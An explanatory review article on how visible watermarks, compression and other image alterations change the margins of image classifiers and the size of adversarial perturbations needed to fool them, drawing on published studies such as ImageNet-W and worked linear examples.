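# How watermarks and other image pre-processing affect adversarial perturbations

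## What counts as altering an image before an attack, and what does the attack do?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The classifier, usually a neural network, takes an image and returns a label such as "washer" or "hamster". Someone who knows the network's internals can calculate how much to change each pixel so that the label changes but the image looks the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this weakness in image classifiers.

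Most of that literature starts from clean photographs, but pictures in circulation have often been stamped with an agency's logo, compressed, cropped or brightened. Such alterations could make a later attack easier or harder, change how large the perturbation must be, or push the classifier towards a different wrong answer. Few researchers have attacked pictures that already had an ordinary visible watermark, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments, and judging which of them are relevant takes some care.

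### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, written x. Each number gives the brightness of one pixel in one colour, from 0 (off) to 1 (full on), so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Ordinary image files store only 256 levels of brightness, which makes the smallest step 1/255, or about 0.004. Some papers count in these levels, so their "16" means 16/255, or about 0.063.

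The network turns x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores Z into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier labels the image "cat".

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 3 − 2 = 1. The model classifies the image correctly while the margin is positive, so an attack has to push it below zero. A watermark can also change the margin before the attack.

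### Measuring the size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation, δ, is a list of numbers that the attacker adds to x, one for each number in x. Two common measures of its size are the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. The L2 norm is calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05.

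The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order, which matters when one of them is a logo. Faint noise that shifts all 150,528 numbers in the image by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12. A small logo that shifts a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours has an L∞ norm of 0.5, about 16 times as large, but an L2 norm of only about 8.7. Neither norm matches human perception very well, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

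### What a gradient-based attack does

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a "loss", a number J(x, y) that is large when the network gives the correct class y of an image x a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient, ∇J, lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each pixel value, and a gradient-based attack uses it to decide how to change each pixel. Computing the gradient exactly requires access to the network's weights, but an attacker without them can estimate it from a similar network.

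The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

FGSM raises or lowers every pixel value by exactly ε, the perturbation budget, depending on the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that value. It tests whether one step of that size, in the direction that looks best from the starting image, is enough to change the model's answer.

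FGSM often works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, a step that changes each input by ε moves the score by ε·m·n. With n = 150,528 and m = 0.01, changing each number by one brightness level, which no one could see, moves the score by almost 6. The margin in the cat example was 1. For the simplest linear classifiers, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. In a deep network, the slope changes along the way, so a longer step may not do more harm. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the method on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest budgets and then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 brightness levels.

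The obvious repair is to take many small steps and look at the slope again after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this, clipping the result so that it never strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD):

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + s · sign(∇J(x_t, y)) )

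Here s is the step size, and Π pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD follows gradients to raise the loss as far as it can within ε of the starting image, which tests whether this search can find an image that the model misclassifies. Mądry and colleagues also started the search from 100,000 random points inside the budget for each of several test images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

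The choice between the two attacks matters. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, scoring each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found. Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the best variant of PGD scored 97.6 out of 100, while FGSM scored 62.9, which placed it among the five worst. If FGSM fails on a watermarked picture, the picture may be hard to attack, or FGSM may have missed a perturbation that would work.

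FGSM and PGD take the budget as given. Other attacks search for the minimum perturbation, the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

The minimum perturbation is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the classifier would give a different answer. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) sets out the exact solution for a linear classifier under the L2 norm. For each rival class, the gap in score between the current class and the rival is divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, and the smallest result is the minimum perturbation. A gap of 1 and a length of 4, for example, give a distance of 0.25. The minimum perturbation therefore depends on the score gap and how steeply it closes, and altering the image could affect either.

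Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool pretends that the network is linear near the current image, steps to where the boundary would be, and repeats until the label changes. Its inventors note that this greedy search has no guarantee of finding the true minimum. What it returns is an estimate that can only err on the large side. Carlini and Wagner went about it differently, choosing a wrong class t in advance and minimising

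‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( highest score of any class other than t − score of t, 0 )

The second term is a penalty that drops to zero once class t scores at least as high as every other class. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty, and the attack searches for the smallest c at which it succeeds.

Attackers can also approach the minimum perturbation size by repeating a fixed-budget attack with different budgets. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes a similar attack, DDN, which does the most damage it can within a limit and then tightens the limit. For fixed-budget attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors) at a stated ε. For minimum-perturbation attacks, they report the mean or median size of δ. That size depends on the attack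 as well as the image. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, FGSM needed perturbations about five times as large as DeepFool's, and more than ten times as large on ImageNet.

### Overlays and other prior alterations

A prior alteration is any change T made once to an image x before the attack starts, so the attack begins from T(x) instead of x. Blurring, adding noise, compression and changing the contrast all count. Invisible watermarking also counts. It uses small pixel changes to encode a hidden message that a decoder can read.

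The case of most interest is the overlay, visible content such as a logo or a line of text blended onto the picture. An overlay that marks ownership or origin is a visible watermark. The usual blending formula is

x' = (1 − αM)x + αMw

where w is the watermark image, M is a mask equal to 1 where the watermark goes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The formula applies to each pixel value separately. A dark pixel of 0.2 under a white logo (w = 1) at half opacity becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it, the logo adds its own edges and brightness, and the contrast of the original picture shrinks by the factor 1 − α.

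In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) used the white-logo version of this formula, with handwritten digits as watermarks. They gave each class its own digit to spoil the images as training data, so their results concern what a network learns, not how easily someone can attack a trained one.

### Three orders of operation

Studies that combine an alteration with an attack do so in different orders, and the difference is easy to lose in an abstract.

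| Order | What the classifier scores | Where the attack computes δ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter, then attack | T(x) + δ | at the altered image T(x) | Is an altered image easier or harder to attack? |
| Attack, then alter | T(x + δ) | at the original x, ignoring T | Does a finished perturbation survive the alteration? |
| The system applies T to everything it receives | T(x + δ) | at x, with or without knowledge of T | How hard is the whole system to attack? |

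For an overlay, a line of algebra shows how much the order matters. Putting x + δ into the blending formula gives

T(x + δ) = T(x) + (1 − αM)δ

If the logo goes on after the attack, it fades the perturbation beneath it: half survives under a half-opaque logo and nothing under a solid one. What survives was also built for the slope at x, which may not be the slope at T(x). If the logo goes on first, δ sits on top at full strength, fitted to the picture as it now stands, and the attack can use the logo's own pixels as well. (In this order researchers normally measure δ from T(x), so the logo does not count towards the budget.)

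Kurakin and colleagues ran the standard experiment on altering images after an attack. They defined the "destruction rate" as the share of images that the classifier gets right again after the alteration, among those it got right before the attack and wrong after it. With 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16 intensity levels, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the perturbations from FGSM and their basic iterated version of it. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for iterated attacks.

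In pipeline pre-processing, the classifier's own system alters every image it receives, attacked or not. Often this is routine, such as cropping and resizing, but it can also be a deliberate defence: *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five such operations, including JPEG compression. The effect on an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied attacks that rely only on the system's answers, not on gradients, and found that a single pre-processing step made them up to seven times less effective. They add that an attacker who knows about the step can do much better.

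Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge about systems that compress each image before classifying it. A black-box attacker doesn't know about the compression, a grey-box attacker can run it but can't compute gradients through it, and a white-box attacker can do both. An attack designed with knowledge of the compression is called an adaptive attack.

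JPEG results transfer poorly between these settings. The destruction rates reported by Kurakin and colleagues make JPEG look like a strong defense. But when Räber and colleagues built JPEG into the system and let the attacker adapt to it, a standard ImageNet network kept only 0.01% accuracy at the same budget of 16 levels. The networks differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap; the attacker's knowledge of the JPEG step is the more likely reason. Neither result applies directly to an image that was compressed before the attack, because the compression is finished before δ is added and can't remove it. In that case, JPEG can only change the image the attack starts from.

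The watermark question falls under the first row of the table, where the image is altered before it is attacked. Evidence from the other two rows can suggest mechanisms but cannot answer it.

### What "adversarial watermark" means

The phrase "adversarial watermark" sounds like exactly the right search term, and it mostly leads elsewhere. It has at least three meanings.

In *Adv-watermark* (Jia, Cao and two co-authors, 2020), the watermark is a real logo or line of text, placed to fool the classifier. The method searches for the position and opacity that most reduce the probability of the correct class, using only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. With a conference logo at quarter scale, it fooled ResNet101 on about 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The overlay is the whole attack, and the method adds no perturbation δ afterwards. Because the search chooses the position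 and opacity to cause errors, the 60% figure probably overstates the harm from a logo that a photographer puts in the usual corner.

The phrase can also mean an invisible watermark that again serves as the attack, because someone has chosen its hidden message so that the pixel changes encoding it also mislead a classifier.

*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (Sadik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that "adversarial watermarks" cut one network's accuracy on photographs of skin disease from 94.4% to 27.6%. The result belongs with the evidence on PGD, because the paper's formula for generating the watermark is the PGD update given above and the attacked images carry no logo or hidden message.

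## What does a watermark do to a classifier before any attack?

A visible watermark changes the pixel values a classifier receives, so it can change the label or shrink the margin before anyone computes a perturbation. Suppose a logo lowers the cat score in the earlier example from 3 to 2.4 and raises the dog score from 2 to 2.1. The label is still "cat", but the margin has dropped from 1 to 0.3 and the probability of "cat" from 67% to 50%. A study that counts only wrong labels would record no effect. Errors can also be concentrated in one class. If a network associates a certain kind of mark with cardboard boxes, the mark will raise the box score whatever the picture shows.

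An overlay can cause these changes in four ways. It can hide content, such as a dog's face behind a logo. It alters pixel statistics such as brightness, contrast and edges. If it contains words, some models can read them and may be pushed towards predicting the objects they name. It may also match a shortcut, which is a feature that happened to accompany a class in the training photographs. A single stock-photo watermark can do all four, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which effects caused it. Finding the cause requires comparisons, for instance with a plain box in the same place.

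### The carton shortcut

A network in training learns to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. The best-known case involving watermarks is ImageNet's "carton" class of cardboard boxes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of its training photographs have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. Their saliency maps, which highlight the regions of a picture that matter most to a network's score, highlighted these characters for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

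None of the cartons in ImageNet's validation set has a watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all images in the set. This is consistent with the network relying on the watermark's characters to identify cartons and having learned too little about the boxes themselves.

A network can rely quite heavily on a watermark even when its accuracy is nearly the same on watermarked and clean pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment with classifiers that tell horses from zebras, each trained with a different share of watermarked pictures. At a share of 25%, accuracy on watermarked and clean test pictures differed by 3.6 points, although the watermark was already among the most influential parts of the image. At the largest share, the difference reached 50 points because the model called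 every watermarked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

The effect is not limited to Chinese characters. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" mark correlated with the class labels in a set of bird pictures at a strength of 0.90. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 98.9% on pictures that followed the training pattern and 66.5% on the worst-affected group. The backgrounds were misleading too, so the mark accounts for only part of that drop.

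### The ImageNet-W test

Saliency maps give only suggestive evidence. A more direct test is to add a watermark to pictures that lack one and see how the outputs change. Li and colleagues did this for the whole ImageNet validation set and called the resulting test set ImageNet-W. They wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of every picture, in white at half opacity. The font size was 36 on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so the text ran across nearly the full width.

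Adding a watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, which means the model misclassified at least 35% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. The 19 models in the main comparison lost an average of 10.7 percentage points, and the least affected model lost 3.1. Training data alone cannot explain why some models lost more than others. A vision transformer (a network that splits the picture into patches and relates them to each other) was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as ResNet-50 and had almost the same accuracy on clean pictures, but it lost only 8.7 points.

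But the watermark made cartons easier to recognise. ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points to 88%, which is only 20 more cartons because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. Whether a watermark hurts or helps therefore depends on what is in the picture. The same characters that made the network classify a goldfish as a carton also led it to recognise a carton it had taken for a pencil sharpener.

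ResNet-50 probably did not label all of the lost pictures "carton". Its average probability for that class rose by 7.6 percentage points, from almost nothing. If it had labelled all of the lost 26.7% as cartons, its carton probability on those pictures would have averaged less than 30%, which is low for a top prediction. The evidence is clearer for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One version lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average carton probability rose by only 0.01 points, so cartons cannot explain those errors.

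Changing the text separates the two effects further. Li and colleagues tried seven overlays on ResNet-50:

| Overlay text | Accuracy lost, all classes (points) | Accuracy gained, carton class (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | 6.1 | 22 |
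| English, letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |

The Arabic overlay reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as the Japanese one, but its gain in accuracy on cartons was much smaller. Some of the harm must therefore come from something other than the carton shortcut, perhaps because the overlay hides image content or alters pixel statistics. All seven texts reduced accuracy, but the losses differed tenfold. That difference is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' inference from these losses that a watermark's presence matters and its content does not. Their suggestion that characters with complex shapes do more damage seems more plausible. They also chose the most harmful of the seven texts for ImageNet-W, so the 26.7-point loss is a poor guide to an average watermark's effect.

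The same team retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using ImageNet pictures overlaid with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. This cut the accuracy loss on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8 and barely changed accuracy on clean pictures. The overlay covered the same pixels as before, so most of the information needed for a correct answer had survived under the characters, and the original last layer had learned to use it poorly.

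### Other classes that respond to watermarks

Carton is the most famous affected class, but there are others. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) took 998 ImageNet pictures and stamped each with a random string of seven symbols at a random position. They made one set each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. They ran the clean and stamped pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet and examined each of the 1,000 class scores separately.

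Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a class score is higher on a randomly chosen stamped picture than on a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the score is unrelated to the stamp, 1 means every stamped picture scores higher than every clean one, and 0 means every stamped picture scores lower.

Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides carton, they raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which is naturally linked to writing. With the other scripts, the most responsive classes included "web site" and "book jacket", where a response to text is reasonable. In GoogLeNet, an older network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Some scores fell, which matters because the margin can shrink when the correct class's score drops as well as when a rival's rises.

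The AUC does not measure errors, though. Stamped pictures could all score slightly higher for a class than unstamped ones, giving an AUC of 1 without changing any label. The 285 sensitive classes in GoogLeNet indicate how widely the characters affect the network's outputs, but not how often it misclassifies a picture.

New classifiers can also inherit this sensitivity. Developers often keep a network trained on ImageNet and replace only its last layer to suit their own classes. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and a different image dataset, and the new class scores still responded to Chinese characters. Dropping the 0.5% of internal features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced the response. A watermark test on such a classifier may measure a shortcut learned from ImageNet, even if no image in the newer training set has a watermark.

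### Overlays that a model can read

Models trained on pictures and text together can also treat a word in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWORDBENCH* by laying transparent words over ImageNet pictures from ten classes. They compared CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures with text, with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output.

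Adding the word "husky" to pictures of cats cut accuracy by 42% with CLIP and by 16% with SigLIP. Adding "church" to pictures of goldfish cut it by 24% and 12%, respectively. Neither word had any effect with DINOv2. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to use writing in images as a clue because it was trained without text.

Their explanation is plausible. Hidden content is an unlikely cause because the words covered the same parts of the same pictures for all three models, and what remained visible was enough for DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP could still be more sensitive to partial covering or to extra edges. Testing a meaningless string of the same shape would have helped to rule that out.

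These percentages are not typical of watermarks in general, because the benchmark needed overlays that did harm. It compares methods for removing an unwanted concept from a model's internal representation. The small classifiers were trained on pictures with the name of their own class written on them ("church" on a church), which teaches a classifier to rely on the words. The most damaging combinations of word and class were then selected. Each class had 50 test pictures, so the 42% drop corresponds to 21 cat pictures.

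Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often process scanned and shared documents that carry watermarks. In *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put half-transparent black marks on 100 images of texts, charts and tables and gave four models multiple-choice questions about them. They reported each model's loss of accuracy relative to its accuracy on the clean documents, so a fall from 50% to 32%, for example, would be a relative loss of 36%.

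The largest loss in the main comparisons was 36%, for the model InternVL-2.5 on chart questions with several correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing on texts and tables. In 11 of 16 combinations of model and document type, marks scattered over five places did more harm than a single mark in either the centre or the top-left corner.

The team also compared the word "MARK", the symbols "###" and a plain rectangle in the same place. The rectangle was more likely to cover the answer, but it reduced performance by only 9% on average, against 14% for "MARK" and 13% for "###", so covering the answer can't explain all of the damage. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning of the text. But "###" has hardly any meaning and did nearly as much damage, so shapes that resemble writing may be enough. On text documents, however, the rectangle hurt one model, mPLUG-DocOwl2, more than either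 kind of writing did, perhaps because covering the answer matters more when the answer is a line of print.

Colour made little difference on average, with black, red and green marks each reducing performance by around 20%. However, these results come from mPLUG-DocOwl2 only, and the effect of colour varied widely between individual tests. On the chart questions with several correct answers, "###" reduced performance by 9% in black and 33% in red. In the same test, "MARK" reduced it by more than 60% in both red and green, so the drop can exceed the headline figure of 36%.

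Xu and colleagues varied the watermarked area from 10% to 80% of the page and found that harm did not increase steadily with size. They suggest that the meaning of a very large mark becomes diluted, but they did not test this. They studied question-answering models rather than classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so applying the result to a classifier's margin is an inference. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an overlay's size as a measure of its effect.

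### Searching for the worst placement

Choosing the watermark's placement separately for each picture produces much higher error rates. Jia and Cao's Adv-watermark search, described earlier, does this with ordinary logos. Averaged over five ImageNet networks, the search caused an error about 97% of the time with square university logos covering 4/9 of the picture, and 69% of the time with logos covering 1/16. The 60% figure given earlier came from a wide, thin conference logo that covered only about 1/42 of the picture.

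These numbers are for the worst placement the search could find. The logo could go anywhere, at any opacity from about 39% to 78%, and one harmful combination was enough for a success. A photographer who stamps every picture at the same position and opacity could see a far lower error rate. Suppose a logo in a random place causes an error 5% of the time. If 50 placements were independent, the chance that at least one causes an error would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring positions give similar results, but it could still be well above 5%.

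Jia and Cao compared ordinary and adversarial watermark placement on 30 pictures, using the VGG16 network. They measured how far the watermark shifted the activity in each layer, relative to the clean picture. The two kinds of placement differed in the top layer, which determines the label, and they report that only the adversarial positions could fool the network. They give no error rate for the ordinary positions, and 30 pictures would be too few for a precise one.

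A search for a harmful logo placement can still cause errors when the logo is kept away from the main subject. In a test on photographs of faces, the team confined the logo to the strips on either side of the face but let the search choose the most harmful spot within them. A university logo caused an error 62% of the time at quarter scale and 54% at one-eighth scale. The team also restricted television-station logos to the upper right corner, which is closer to normal practice, but they show only successful examples of these.

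None of these studies gives an error rate for a small logo in one fixed corner. ImageNet-W comes closest because every picture in it has the same mark in the same place, but its text runs across the middle and resembles a known shortcut. A small corner logo that matches no shortcut probably reduces accuracy by less than the 10.7 points that models lost on average there. Accuracy figures don't measure how much the logo narrows the margin on pictures that keep their correct label.

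## Why would an overlay change the perturbation an attack needs?

An overlay can make an attack easier or harder by changing both the margin and how quickly the margin shrinks as the image is perturbed. The combined effect can be worked out by hand for a linear classifier, and the result holds approximately for neural networks. This argument is theoretical, so its implications for real watermarks are inferences until someone tests them.

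### A classifier with four pixels

Take a picture of four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), and a classifier that computes a single score:

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and b = 0.5

Here w is a list of weights, not the watermark image from the earlier blending formula. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog", so for a picture of a cat the score is also the margin. This picture scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2.

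Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the attacker has to bring it down by 1.2. Under the L∞ norm no pixel may move by more than ε. The best plan is the FGSM step, which moves every pixel by the full ε, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, which makes 6ε in total. The sum of the sizes of the weights is called the L1 norm, so

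minimum L∞ perturbation = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ = 1.2 / 6 = 0.20

At exactly 0.20 the score is zero, and the label changes just beyond that.

Under the L2 norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. Its size is |f(x)| divided by the L2 norm of w, or 1.2/√10 ≈ 0.38, and the perturbation is (−0.24, 0.12, −0.12, 0.24). *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that for any norm used to measure δ, the minimum size is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

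### One overlay in four places

Now put a half-opaque white logo on a single pixel, which moves that pixel halfway to 1.

| Pixel under the logo | Its weight | Change in the pixel | Score | Minimum L∞ perturbation | Minimum L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.267 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.242 | 0.46 |
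| 4 | −2 | 0.3 → 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.16 |

The same logo increases the perturbation the attack needs by a third when it covers pixel 1 and reduces it by a quarter when it covers pixel 2. The logo changes the score but not the weights. Brightness in pixel 2 counts against "cat", so a logo there takes 0.3 off the score before the attack begins, and the attacker only has to remove the other 0.9. The logo's change to the image does not count towards the attacker's budget. So even with four pixels and one kind of logo, whether a watermark makes a picture easier to attack depends on where it is placed.

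In a full-sized picture, a logo raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these effects tend to cancel. In the earlier FGSM example, where the average weight was 0.01, the attack moved the score by almost 6. A logo that shifts a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours could move that score by 1.5 at most, and only if every weight beneath it had the same sign. If the signs were random, the typical shift would be about 0.09. By this estimate, a small logo should barely affect the minimum perturbation unless the classifier's weights happen to line up with it, as they do with a learned shortcut such as ImageNet's carton watermark.

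### From four pixels to a network

A network has no fixed weights, but at any given picture its scores have a slope with respect to each pixel. That gradient plays the part of w. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, write the resulting estimate for any norm:

minimum perturbation ≈ the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

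Here f_c is the score of the current class, and q is 1 for an L∞ attack and 2 for an L2 attack. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) uses this rule with gradients in place of fixed weights. With a single rival class, the rule gives the margin divided by the size of the gradient.

A network's gradient depends on the image, so an overlay can change both the margin and the L1 norm of the gradient. Suppose a watermark cuts the margin from 1 to 0.6 and the norm from 50 to 25. The estimated perturbation, which is the margin divided by the norm, rises from 0.020 to 0.024. The attacker needs a larger perturbation even though the classifier's confidence has fallen.

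In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) indirectly tested how well a linear estimate works for neural networks, which are nonlinear. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of a picture wrong, the distance to the nearest error must be about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance for most pictures was close to the linear prediction. The largest differences came from a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked pictures), where the errors were further away than predicted.

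There is also some evidence that the margin alone indicates how large a perturbation an attack needs. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used Croce and Hein's attack to estimate the minimum perturbation for each of 10,000 test pictures on 32 adversarially trained networks. They ranked the pictures by margin and by minimum perturbation, then compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of pictures and 0 when they agree on half. For 30 of the networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, which means that the picture with the larger margin also needed the larger perturbation in roughly 84% to 92% of pairs. For the other two networks, it was only 0.28 and 0.43.

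This is limited evidence about watermarks, because Ngnawé and colleagues compared different ordinary pictures and left inputs from other distributions to future work. For most networks, a watermarked copy is such an input. The ranking also works only if the gradient is roughly comparable from picture to picture, and an overlay may well change that.

### Where the estimate fails

**Curved boundaries.** The estimate assumes that the slope at the picture holds all the way to the boundary. If the slope steepens along the way, the boundary is nearer than it looks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out by how much, using the loss instead of the score. Let c be the rise in loss that would change the label, g the size of the gradient and ν the largest curvature, which measures how fast the slope itself grows. The minimum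 L2 perturbation is then at least

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

as long as a quadratic curve describes the loss well, and it equals this value when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1 and g = 1, the straight-line estimate is 1. A curvature of 4 brings the distance down to 0.5. Two copies of a picture, one watermarked and one clean, could therefore have the same loss and the same gradient and still differ twofold in how much perturbation they need.

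The straight-line picture describes hardened networks much better than the ordinary ones that most people use. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 brightness levels, the same team's ordinary network kept 38% accuracy against FGSM, which uses only the initial slope, but 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, which flattened the loss surface, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the estimate into a guarantee by replacing the slope at the picture with the steepest slope anywhere nearby. If the margin is 1 and no gradient within a distance of 0.05 is larger than 100, then no perturbation smaller than 0.01 can change the label, because the margin shrinks by at most 100 per unit of distance. The guaranteed distance equals the true minimum for linear classifiers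 but can be far below it for networks, since a single steep spot in the neighbourhood lowers the guarantee.

**Several rival classes.** The class with the second-highest score may not be the one that takes the smallest perturbation to reach. In the earlier example, the scores were 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Suppose the gradient norm is 50 for the gap between cat and dog and 200 for the gap between cat and fox. Then reaching "dog" takes a perturbation of 1/50 = 0.02, while reaching "fox" takes only 2/200 = 0.01. If a watermark raises the dog score to 2.3 and changes nothing else, the margin shrinks by 30%, but the minimum perturbation stays at 0.01 because reaching "dog" still takes 0.7/50 = 0.014.

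Ford and colleagues applied the linear rule to the errors an ImageNet network made on noisy copies of a panda photograph. This gave an estimated distance of 0.246 to the class "miniature poodle", and a targeted attack reached that class at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

**Vanishing gradients.** Attacks such as PGD usually follow the gradient of the loss, which can vanish even when the decision boundary has not moved. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 50 changes neither the labels nor the minimum perturbations, because the gap between scores and the gradient of that gap grow by the same factor. But it pushes the softmax probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer may round the gradient of the loss to zero, leaving FGSM with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein based their attack on score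 gaps partly for this reason.

The scores can also be flat around a picture and drop steeply a little further out. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how training a network to have small gradients at its training pictures can produce sharp curvature close by, which makes the linear approximation meaningless. Some supposed defences only hide gradients in this way, and an overlay could do something similar by accident. If a watermark makes the network extremely confident, as a shortcut might, a failed attack on the marked copy could mean either that the boundary is far away or that the attack had no usable gradient.

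### Pixels that cannot go any further

The formula also ignores that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If a fully opaque white logo covers pixel 2 of the small picture, the pixel becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.6, so the formula gives 0.6/6 = 0.10. But that result requires brightening pixel 2, which is already at its maximum. The change must come from the other three pixels, and the absolute values of their weights add up to 5. The true minimum is therefore 0.6/5 = 0.12, and an attack with a budget of 0.11 would fail even though the formula predicts success.

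Attacks handle the limit differently. DeepFool computes the unrestricted step and then clips the result back into range. Here its first step of 0.10 leaves a score of 0.1, and further small steps approach 0.12. Croce and Hein's attack accounts for the limits when computing the step, so it would reach 0.12 directly.

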